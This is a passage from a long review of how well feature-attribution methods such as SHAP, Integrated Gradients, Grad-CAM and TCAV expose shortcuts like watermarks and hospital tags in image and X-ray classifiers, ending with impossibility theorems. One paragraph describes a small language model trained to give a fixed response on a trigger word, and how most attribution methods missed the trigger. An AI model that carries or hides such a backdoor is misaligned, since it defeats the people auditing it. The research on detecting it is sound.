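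The first of two possible defences of the explanation methods is that a flat line is not always a failure. A checkpoint might reach 60% accuracy by recognising only the clearest watermarks and ignoring the birds. A faithful map could then score close to 100% early on and have little room to rise. However, this defence does not apply to a line that stayed flat at a low share, and no method consistently finished near 100%.

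The other defence is that noise lowers Attr%. If a region covers 5% of the image and its pixels score ten times as high as the rest, a viewer would notice it at once, but its share would be only 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or 34%. A low share therefore does not prove that a person would miss the shortcut. This defence works better for the final scores than for the trends, because the share should still rise during training as the altered pixels' scores grow relative to the rest.

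Bacha and George varied the strength of the shortcut across networks, rather than following one network over time, by increasing the proportion of sheep images with the red square. As accuracy on sheep images without the square fell, their method assigned more importance to the square in the training images. This suggests that an explanation can follow a growing shortcut when it uses the training data.

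Another approach is to remove a feature and measure the effect. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) find a named concept in an image, such as a smile, hide it and record how the network's output changes. On photographs of faces and everyday scenes, their scores matched reference attributions more closely than the scores from two earlier concept-based methods did. But the reference attributions also came from hiding the concept, which could inflate the agreement. The method also needs someone to name the concept first, so it is better suited to testing for a suspected shortcut than to finding a new one.

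### Fainter and weaker shortcuts

In another 100 runs, Zhou and colleagues varied how visible the alteration was, for example by changing the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP gave larger watermarks a larger share, but the other combinations showed no consistent trend. SHAP was therefore least useful for faint watermarks, which people are also most likely to overlook.

They also raised r from 0.5 to 1, so that the bird became informative again, as it would be in real data. The right share is then less certain, because an accurate network can use the bird as well. They derived a minimum from Shapley values. If a(F) is the accuracy possible with only the features F, M is the altered region and O is the rest of the image, the value of M is

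v(M) = ½ [ a(M) − a(∅) + a(M ∪ O) − a(O) ]

For a perfect network, a(∅) = 0.5, a(M) = a(M ∪ O) = 1, and a(O) is at most r. Dividing M's Shapley value by the total value of 0.5 gives M a share of at least 1.5 − r. With r = 0.8, M should get at least 70%. The share SHAP assigned to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but the shares it assigned to the other alterations did not, even though SHAP approximates Shapley values.

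This test becomes less convincing as r approaches 1. At r = 1, the definition sets a(M) equal to the network's full accuracy because the alteration identifies the label in the data, whether or not the network uses it. Even for a network that used only the bird, the definition would require half of the attribution to go to the watermark. Observational SHAP similarly divided attribution between the two temperature sensors. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this consequence of their definition is counter-intuitive. The results at r = 0.5 do not depend on it.

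### Watermarks that carry no information

Another possible explanation for SHAP's success with watermarks is that they are bright and have sharp edges. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience*, using photographs of cats and dogs. They trained some networks with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, some with it on half of each, and some without it. Only the first group could use the watermark as a shortcut, and they did, as shown by their score for telling cats from dogs (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), which fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

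Clark and colleagues then explained all the networks on the same test images, with and without the watermark. They used Integrated Gradients, the gradient-based version of SHAP, two versions of LRP, and Deconvolution, an older method related to Guided Backpropagation. In every group, watermarked pixels received about twice the average attribution. Whether the test image had the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut or evenly distributed in training accounted for at most 3%. The watermark received even more attribution in networks trained without it than in the others.

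They also reversed the colour coding, so that bright pixels had low values. The pictures were the same and the networks classified them about as well, but with SHAP and one version of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the attribution where it appeared. This is probably because these methods multiply by the pixel's value, which also preserved the bird's outline in the randomisation tests.

This makes a single heat map weak evidence of a shortcut. An engineer who sees a highlighted watermark cannot tell whether the network uses it, and may discard a sound network. The same problem casts doubt on SHAP's high scores for watermarks in the bird experiment and would explain why larger watermarks scored higher. It cannot explain why scores rose during training, because the test images were the same in every epoch. Clark and colleagues tested only one network design with default settings, and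 their shortcut was weaker than the one in the bird photographs because the animals still helped predict the label.

Other images give a more favourable result. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, placed shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. When the backgrounds carried no information, three attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, put 94% to 96% of the attribution for a convolutional network on the foreground object. This fell to 50% to 53% when the backgrounds helped to predict the label, so the attributions did respond to what these networks had learned. The share fell less for a vision transformer, which compares patches from across the whole image, from 68% to 71% down to 49% to 58%.

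Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, evaluate attributions without needing an accurate network. They remove one part of the input, such as a bird's wing, and take the change in the network's output as the correct attribution for that part. They also train the network on images with missing parts, so that removing a part does not make its output unreliable. This could help at early checkpoints, where low accuracy is little guide to what the network uses.

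None of the nine methods tested consistently matched the correct attributions. On bird silhouettes, the best similarity score was 0.38 out of 1. The plain gradient scored 0.98 on a table with three features, but that test lowered each feature by one hundredth of its range and recorded the change in output, which is almost the definition of a gradient. The score is therefore weak evidence of the method's value elsewhere.

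### Attention and trigger words

Zhou and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment on beer reviews. They replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in reviews with one label and with "a" in reviews with the other. The network reached more than 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles.

The network also had an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight and combines the words accordingly. Many researchers have read these weights as explanations. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than an even spread would have given them. One likely reason is that the network blends information from neighbouring words before it computes the weights, so another word can carry the information about an article.

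In a variant, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. One network concentrated its attention on exactly those words. Across ten more training runs, the share of attention on them averaged 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, although every network was more than 97% accurate. An explanation that looks right for one trained network may therefore fail for its replacement, even with the same data and training procedure.

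Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, trained to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared. In the version that responded most reliably, deleting each word in turn and measuring the effect put 100% of the attribution on the trigger, while Integrated Gradients put 4% there. Two ways of approximating Shapley values gave 67% and 13.5%, so an engineer can't judge how much to trust a result just from knowing that it came from "SHAP". In the less reliable version, no method put more than 8% on the trigger.

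### Planted and real artefacts

Watermarks, blur and compression noise occur in real datasets, but random labels make the planted versions unusually strong. A real shortcut usually competes with genuine evidence and works only some of the time. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) raises the same objection to studies that insert artificial words into text, and uses less extreme shortcuts instead. An explanation method should find strong shortcuts more easily, so failing to find them is more informative than finding them.

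Planted artefacts may also be too conspicuous. Researchers often test explanations on brain scans with artificial lesions, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) does. Clark and colleagues warn that these lesions can make a method look better than it is if they stand out from the tissue, and they call for features that blend into the background.

Some shortcuts have no location, so a heat map has no particular region to highlight. Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal photographs in one dataset and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. Networks learned to use the difference in brightness, and their scores fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when it no longer predicted the label. Even for a local shortcut, one map may not be enough. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that most analyses examine one image at a time,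 and instead compares the ranking of image regions across a whole dataset and several models.

### Rehearsing a method before relying on it

Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a "dry run" before interpreting the network they care about, in which they train networks that are guaranteed to use certain known features and check that the planned explanation method highlights those features. A team that wants to monitor training should also test the method on intermediate checkpoints, since it may work on the finished network without tracking the changes that led to it.

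The later results suggest adding a control network, trained with the same watermark spread evenly over both labels. If its maps look like those of the network that relies on the watermark, the method does not distinguish a shortcut from a mark that is merely conspicuous. The results also suggest repeating the rehearsal with several random starts and several kinds of artefact, including faint ones. SHAP would have passed a rehearsal that used only large watermarks, and the team might then have trusted it to find a shift in colour.

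## Hospital tags in X-rays: can people find a shortcut nobody told them about?

Rehearsing with planted shortcuts prepares a team for the kinds of shortcut it has already thought of, but the dangerous one may be something nobody suspects. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and is ready for use in a hospital. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images. Adebayo, who also led the 2018 randomisation tests, and his colleagues wanted to know whether explanations would help her find the fault.

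### Planting the tag

They used children's hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis from 0 to 4, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they planted a shortcut in the images of a single class: a tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag marked the pre-puberty group. The labels stayed correct, unlike the reassigned labels in the bird experiment, so a network could still learn from the bones.

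They therefore had to check that each network really used the shortcut, which they did with a "spurious score":

score = P( f(x with the tag) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the class the network chooses for image x, and j is the class the tag marks. If a network places 100 untagged X-rays outside the pre-puberty group, and adding the tag moves 90 of them into it, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as defective if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts.

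Anyone who suspects the tag can calculate this score without an explanation method. Explanations are most needed when nobody suspects it.

### Comparing maps from normal and defective networks

The researchers tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, and compared heat maps using SSIM, the similarity score from the randomisation tests. They defined three measures:

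- **Known-signal detection** compares a defective network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the maps that a defective and a normal network give for the same untagged image. A high value is bad, because an engineer with only untagged images would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm** compares the two networks' maps for the same tagged image. A high value is bad here too, because the normal network ignores the tag. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map for the defective one.

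For the hand X-rays with the hospital tag, the averages were:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat similarity scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. On this scale, all four methods found the tag when the researchers knew to look for it. But the normal networks' maps also resembled the ideal map, scoring 0.46 to 0.61, although these networks ignored the tag. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.76 for normal networks and 0.71 for defective ones, so its maps matched the tag slightly better when the network was not using it. Clark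 and colleagues also found that watermarks received attribution whether or not they had been a shortcut.

The blurred background was much harder to find. Known-signal detection never exceeded 0.21 on the hand X-rays or 0.35 on any task, even though the researchers knew where the blur was.

### Different maps, but no usable warning

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. The scores directly support this only for Guided Backpropagation, whose score was 0.75. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so someone comparing the defective and normal networks' maps side by side would have seen different pictures.

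The difference between the maps is a warning only if maps from two normal networks differ less. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind from different random seeds, but did not report how much the normal networks' maps differed from one another.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo, made a comparison of this kind in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). They trained the same type of network twice on chest X-rays and compared the two sets of maps. For SmoothGrad, the similarity was 0.176 for collapsed lungs and 0.270 for pneumonia. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients also scored below 0.5 on both tasks. SmoothGrad's maps therefore differed more between two ordinary networks than between a normal and a defective network in the tag experiment.

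The two studies used different images and networks, so their scores are only roughly comparable. Still, the results suggest that Adebayo and colleagues were right for a different reason. The maps do change when a network learns a shortcut, but they may change just as much when engineers retrain a sound network. The engineer in the example also has no normal network to compare with hers.

Choosing a method with more repeatable maps does not solve this. XRAI, which scores regions instead of single pixels, had the most repeatable maps in Arun and colleagues' study, with similarities of 0.643 and 0.836. But its maps also stayed too similar to the originals after the researchers randomised all the network's weights, so some of this repeatability may come from the image rather than from what the network learned.

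### A classifier trained on heat maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than these measures reveal. They first showed that the measures are hard to interpret. They made ideal heat maps, which highlight a planted stripe exactly when a network relies on it, and "random" maps, which are just noise. The cause for concern score was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the random ones.

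Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, found a similarity below 0.00023 for two images of random noise. The small constant C₂ in the SSIM formula probably explains the difference. If the values in the maps vary little compared with C₂, the constant dominates and any two maps score close to 1. Labels such as "weak" and "high" therefore cannot be compared across studies without checking how each study scaled its maps.

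To compute their own measure, the Explainer Divergence Score, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks that relied on a planted artefact and 100 that did not. They used heat maps from 70 of each to train a separate classifier to tell, from a single map, which kind of network had produced it. They then tested the classifier on maps from the other 60 networks. The score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where guessing would give 50%.

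With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on simple flat shapes and at least 98% of the time on coloured three-dimensional ones. It was still right at least 98% of the time on three-dimensional images from an unaffected class without the artefact, even though people could see nothing suspicious in the maps for those images.

The classifier had a large advantage over the engineer because it learned from 70 networks with the same defect it later had to detect. She could not train such a classifier without already knowing the shortcut. The experiment still shows that a shortcut can leave traces throughout a network's explanations, at least for toy images, and that a person looking at the maps may miss them.

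### Concepts and influential training images

Heat maps leave the viewer to work out what a highlighted region means. Concept activation instead measures how much a network's output depends on something a person has named, such as a wrist or a hospital tag. Adebayo and colleagues used a version called TCAV. The user collects images that contain the concept and others that do not, runs them through the network and records the activations h, the numbers inside one of its layers. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups, and its weights give a direction v that stands for the concept. The network's sensitivity to the concept, for class k, is

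S(x) = ∇ₕ fₖ(h(x)) · v

where fₖ is the score for class k. A positive value means that moving the activations towards the concept raises the score.

For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the finger joints, forearm bones and wrist, which doctors examine to judge a child's age. When the researchers also tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV identified the networks that relied on them. It gave fewer false alarms than heat maps but worked poorly on the blur. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between defective and normal networks. This does not prove that the two were alike, but it gave the engineer no reason to suspect a tag.

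Software can propose concepts by cutting images into segments, so the user wouldn't have to think of them. In the researchers' trial, this method isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and failed for the stripes and the blur.

They also ranked training images by influence, an estimate of how much the loss on a test image would change if the network had trained without a given image. When they explained a tagged X-ray to see whether a network relied on the tag, more tagged training images ranked near the top. But someone has to choose a tagged X-ray and notice what the top images have in common. For defective networks, more of the top images also belonged to the correct class, which could make them look better than sound networks.

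### The study with 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers randomly chose who would hear about possible shortcuts beforehand. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, as a control, only the network's predictions. The median ratings were:

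| Participants saw | Uninformed, normal network | Uninformed, defective network | Informed, normal network | Informed, defective network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No uninformed group conclusively rejected the defective networks. Among informed participants, only those with TCAV did, with a median of 2.

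The explanations still helped somewhat when people had not been told about the shortcut. All three groups with explanations gave defective networks a median rating of 3, against 4 for the control group, and Adebayo and colleagues mark these results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, people also rated normal networks higher than defective ones. Influential training images lowered the rating for normal networks to 3 as well, so they may simply have made people more cautious. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and an engineer that unsure might investigate further or approve the network anyway.

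Medians on a five-point scale are also a coarse measure. Informed participants who saw only predictions preferred the defective networks, which is hard to explain except as noise or a misleading impression of accuracy. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. The task involved dogs, so the study provides little direct evidence about radiologists reading X-rays.

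Evidence from clinicians supports this. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) cites a randomised study in which a systematically biased model made clinicians' decisions worse, and explanations did not offset the harm.

### Shortcuts that heat maps exposed

Researchers have nevertheless found real shortcuts with attribution. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network and an older type of image classifier, both trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses accurately. Heat maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but those for the older classifier highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their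 source.

People rarely look through such a large collection picture by picture, and the tags had gone unnoticed until the heat maps highlighted them. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's decision but hardly affected the neural network. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". As with the watermarked birds, high test accuracy had not revealed the problem.

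DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the design of networks that other researchers had reported as accurate at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive images came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and the negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

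Saliency maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped these letters between positive and negative X-rays, the predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted accordingly. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The researchers also found that the networks used the position of the shoulders, which differed between the sources.

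Testing at another hospital may not catch every such fault. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If these are related to the diagnosis at both hospitals, a network can use them and still pass an external test.

These successes fit the conditions under which Adebayo and colleagues say attribution works. The shortcut was visible, the researchers explained images that contained it, and they explained the class that it predicted. DeGrave and colleagues also had good reason to suspect their data. In both cases the researchers got only a hypothesis from the heat map, and they confirmed it by changing the image. We can't tell from these cases how often attribution finds an unknown shortcut, because shortcuts that nobody finds go unreported.

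### Searching many maps at once

A person can look closely at only a few maps. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that finding shortcuts in medical images this way requires experts to review large sets by hand. It instead uses an image generator to edit X-rays and identify what changes a network's prediction.

Lapuschkin and colleagues reduced the work with SpRAy, a method that automatically groups similar heat maps so that a person can review the groups. It separated the horse pictures into four groups, two of which showed the source tag. It also revealed that the neural network that had looked sound was identifying aeroplanes using the padding that the software added to make each image square, which was usually a plain strip of blue sky. The researchers had missed this fault when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. SpRAy exposed it without being given a description of it, but someone still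 had to recognise that padding was not a valid reason for seeing an aeroplane.

Some shortcuts are invisible even to experts. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot say which features reveal it. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 X-rays in which the diagnosis matched the patient's sex in all but 50. They trained a second network for the same task on balanced data, and a third to predict sex. They then ranked image regions by their typical attribution in each network.

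After they removed what the balanced network's ranking could explain, the rankings of the biased network and the sex predictor correlated at 0.76 to 0.92. The correlation fell towards zero as they balanced the biased network's training data. The method can therefore detect a shortcut that nobody can see in a single map, but only if someone suspects that the network is using sex, has every patient's sex on record and can assemble a balanced training set.

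Recent work tries to automate the search for shortcuts. Doctors usually treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray, so a network may learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses an AI agent to find such features. In one version the agent looks for tubes and drains, and in another it looks for any cue that is not itself evidence of a collapsed lung. The second version doesn't require anyone to describe the shortcut in advance, but the agent must know enough medicine to distinguish such cues from signs of the disease.

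### Heat maps and radiologists

Hospitals mostly use heat maps to check individual predictions, assuming a doctor will notice when the map highlights the wrong place. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group did the same to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the outlines was on average 26.6% worse than the benchmark. Its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the point the benchmark radiologists chose.

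The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for small findings and complicated shapes. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% worse. Its overlap was better than the radiologists' for two findings, consolidation and collapsed areas of lung. Low resolution is part of the problem, because the Grad-CAM map was a grid of 14 by 14 cells stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide.

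A map that agrees with radiologists is plausible, but it may not be faithful to how the network reached its answer. Saporta and colleagues explain that a map in the wrong place could mean the network uses a shortcut and the method reveals it, the network is sound and the method misrepresents it, or both are at fault. They call the second case a nightmare because a hospital would reject a good network. A network that is interpretable by design would remove some of this ambiguity. *MedicalPatchNet* classifies patches of an X-ray separately and combines the results, so its map is part of the computation. On the same ten findings, it scored 0.907 for telling positive from negative images, compared with 0.908 for a standard network.

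Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps reveal individual errors after a network moves to a new hospital. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then examined 303,768 decisions by each network on images from there, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. They scored each map by its enrichment:

E = (share of attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

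If the chest covers 60% of the image and receives 96% of the attribution, E is 1.6, which was typical for the convolutional network.

Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were false, so there were many errors to catch, but enrichment hardly helped to catch them. At the original hospital, it ranked the convolutional network's correct findings above its false ones 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The network's own confidence did so 65% of the time. Adding enrichment to an error detector based on confidence did not improve this kind of score by more than about one percentage point at any site.

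In Hanoi, it made the convolutional network's detector worse. At the original hospital, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence, and the detector had learned this pattern. In Hanoi, they were associated with fewer errors. A different mix of diseases probably caused much of the reversal, but a hospital relying on the detector would have had no warning of it.

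For the convolutional network there is a mathematical reason not to treat the map as a second opinion. Before Grad-CAM discards its negative values, the map M satisfies

Σ over u, v of M(u, v) = HW(z − b)

where H and W are the height and width of the map's grid, z is the network's score for the finding and b is a constant. The map takes the evidence already counted in the score and spreads it over the image. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence in the wrong patient, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, just as it does for a correct finding. A chest drain would also count as plausible by this measure.

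Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the maps, and few others have done so. The systematic review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* found 14 studies of explanations for breast imaging. Five judged the explanations only by whether they looked plausible, two tested them on data from elsewhere, and none measured how they affected the people reading the scans.

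## Two proofs about what attributions cannot show

Experiments with watermarks and hospital tags show where particular explanation methods fail, but not whether a better method or a more careful reader would have succeeded. Two mathematical results are more general. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) is about what anyone can infer from the attributions of one fixed network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) is about what happens to a ranking of features when engineers retrain a model.

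### Complete and linear methods

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers every attribution method with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness is the property, familiar from Integrated Gradients, that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. Here the baseline X′ can be a whole dataset as well as a single input, so its output is an average:

Σ over i of aᵢ = f(x) − E[f(X′)]

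An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of one-feature functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the entire model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, and users often take this as a reason to trust them.

Many of those users want to know how the model behaves near an input. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would help, and an engineer may ask whether a watermark's pixels affect a diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues cite the example of Liu and colleagues, who analyzed cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

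### Why a zero can hide a steep slope

Suppose someone sees only a feature's attribution, a, and has to decide whether the feature affects the output near the input. Let h(a) be the probability that they answer yes. Sensitivity is the lowest value of h(a) over all models in which the feature does have an effect, and specificity is the lowest value of 1 − h(a) over all models in which it does not. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any way of interpreting its attributions,

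specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who relies on the attribution alone cannot guarantee doing better than guessing. Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering yes gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

A model with one feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare two functions:

f(x) = 0  and  f(x) = k(x − x²)

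The flat function f(x) = 0 and the curved function f(x) = kx(1 − x) both equal zero at the baseline, x = 0, and at the input, x = 1. With only one feature, completeness fixes its attribution at f(1) − f(0), which is zero for both functions. But the curved function has derivative k(1 − 2x), which is −k at the input. If k is 100, raising the feature from 1 to 1.01 lowers the curved function's output by about 1, while the flat function's output does not change. Since the attribution is zero either way, the user has the same probability h(0) of answering yes. Sensitivity is therefore at most h(0) and specificity at most 1 − h(0), so their sum cannot exceed 1.

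Integrated Gradients gives zero because the function rises over the first half of the path from the baseline and falls by the same amount over the second. The method can also make the reverse error. The function −ReLU(1 − 2x) is −1 at the baseline and flat from x = ½ onwards, so the feature receives an attribution of 1 even though small changes near the input have no effect.

Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. If a model ignores every feature except one, that feature must get the same attribution as in the one-feature case. The general proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes it further away, where the baseline is, to give the attribution any chosen value.

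The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes at least some values outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks meet this last condition. The proof does not apply to linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly.

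The plain gradient does not have this problem for very small changes, because it is 0 for the flat function and −k for the curved one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always determine whether a feature matters in a sufficiently small neighbourhood, while complete and linear methods can still fail there. This is the opposite of the case that motivated Integrated Gradients, in which a feature had raised the output but the gradient at the input was zero. The total change since the baseline and the slope at the input are different quantities, so a method that measures one can be wrong about the other.

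### Tests on eight datasets

Networks might avoid such functions in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested some trained networks. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds. They then took 20 test examples and raised and lowered one feature at a time by as much as 10% of its range.

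They knew from the resulting outputs whether raising the feature increased the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to predict both from the attributions, using 40 different cut-offs for what counted as a large attribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to random guessing on images.

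The image results are less relevant to practice than the table results. Bilodeau and colleagues treated every pixel as a separate feature and tested a sample of ten, while an engineer would usually ask about a whole object or mark. Simpler methods succeeded on some tables, but this is of limited help because nobody could have known beforehand which method would work on which table.

### Querying the network directly

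Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs to answer it. To find out whether a feature matters within a distance δ of the input, one can choose n random values in that range and report an effect if the output changes at any of them. A feature with no effect never triggers the test, so its specificity is 1. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, and a change of at least ε counts as an effect, the sensitivity is

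1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The limit L matters because it rules out narrow spikes that random values would miss. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, with the same L and sizes of change, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations give perfect specificity and a sensitivity above 90%. Testing 1,000 probe inputs this way at each of 100 checkpoints would take 2 billion evaluations, four times as many as LIME with 5,000 altered copies per input.

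Someone also has to choose which features to test, as with the hospital tag in X-rays, whose score came from a direct query. The guarantee requires a value for L, which is hard to establish for a large network.

### How much the worst case matters

Sensitivity and specificity, as defined here, depend on the worst model in the class, so a method that was right for nearly every network anyone trains could still fail because of one strange function. SHAP may therefore be right most of the time even though the theorem shows that the user has no guarantee of this without knowing more about the model.

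Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this by averaging over simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, and for a range of baselines, a complete and linear method gives an attribution with the opposite sign to the slope in 25% to 50% of these models. These models are still artificial, so the experiments on trained networks are the stronger reply.

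Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask instead what a user would need to know for an explanation to be useful. Their user knows that the model belongs to some class of functions F. After seeing the prediction for one input, the user can narrow this to F_predict, the functions that give that prediction. After seeing the explanation, the user can narrow it to F_explain, the functions that also give that explanation. For a random sample S of inputs, the explanation is informative if

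Pr( F_explain restricted to S ⊊ F_predict restricted to S ) > 0

The explanation must have some chance of ruling out a previously possible set of predictions on the sample. This requirement is weak, since even a small restriction near the input counts.

Gradients are uninformative if the model can be any differentiable function, even when their size is limited, because bending the function in a tiny region can always change the gradient at the input without changing the predictions on the sample. Gradients become informative if they are bounded and also change slowly as the input changes. These results are compatible with the favourable result for gradients by Bilodeau and colleagues, because the neighbourhood in which a gradient is reliable may be too small to contain any other input the model will ever receive.

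For SHAP, Günther and colleagues studied decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Interventional SHAP is uninformative if the trees can have any depth, but informative if their depth is limited. An input's SHAP values depend on the model's overall average and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with it. A deep enough tree can produce any predictions on a sample by confining them to tiny regions that avoid those points.

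Their definition covers only data of the usual kind, which matters for safety because it leaves out cases such as sensor failures. In the example of the two temperature sensors, the readings always agree, so the linear model's prediction for one non-zero reading determines its predictions for all the others. The attributions are therefore uninformative under this definition, although they would show an engineer which sensor failure to worry about.

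Günther and colleagues think uninformative explanations matter less for exploring data or debugging code than for safety-critical and legal uses, where people expect to rely on them. They suggest providing evidence about the model's stability along with the explanation. Engineers cannot assume this stability, because a ReLU network's gradient jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off. However, showing that the gradient is stable around the particular input can be enough.

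### Rankings that change with retraining

Knowing more about one model does not settle what its replacement will do. Caraker and colleagues study global rankings, which order the features by their average importance over a dataset, and define three properties that a user might want:

- A ranking is **faithful** to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is **stable** if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure could return.
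- It is **complete** if it decides the order of every pair of features, without ties.

Two of these terms have other meanings elsewhere. Here, completeness is unrelated to attributions adding up to a total, and faithfulness means agreement with the attributions, whether or not they reflect what the model computes.

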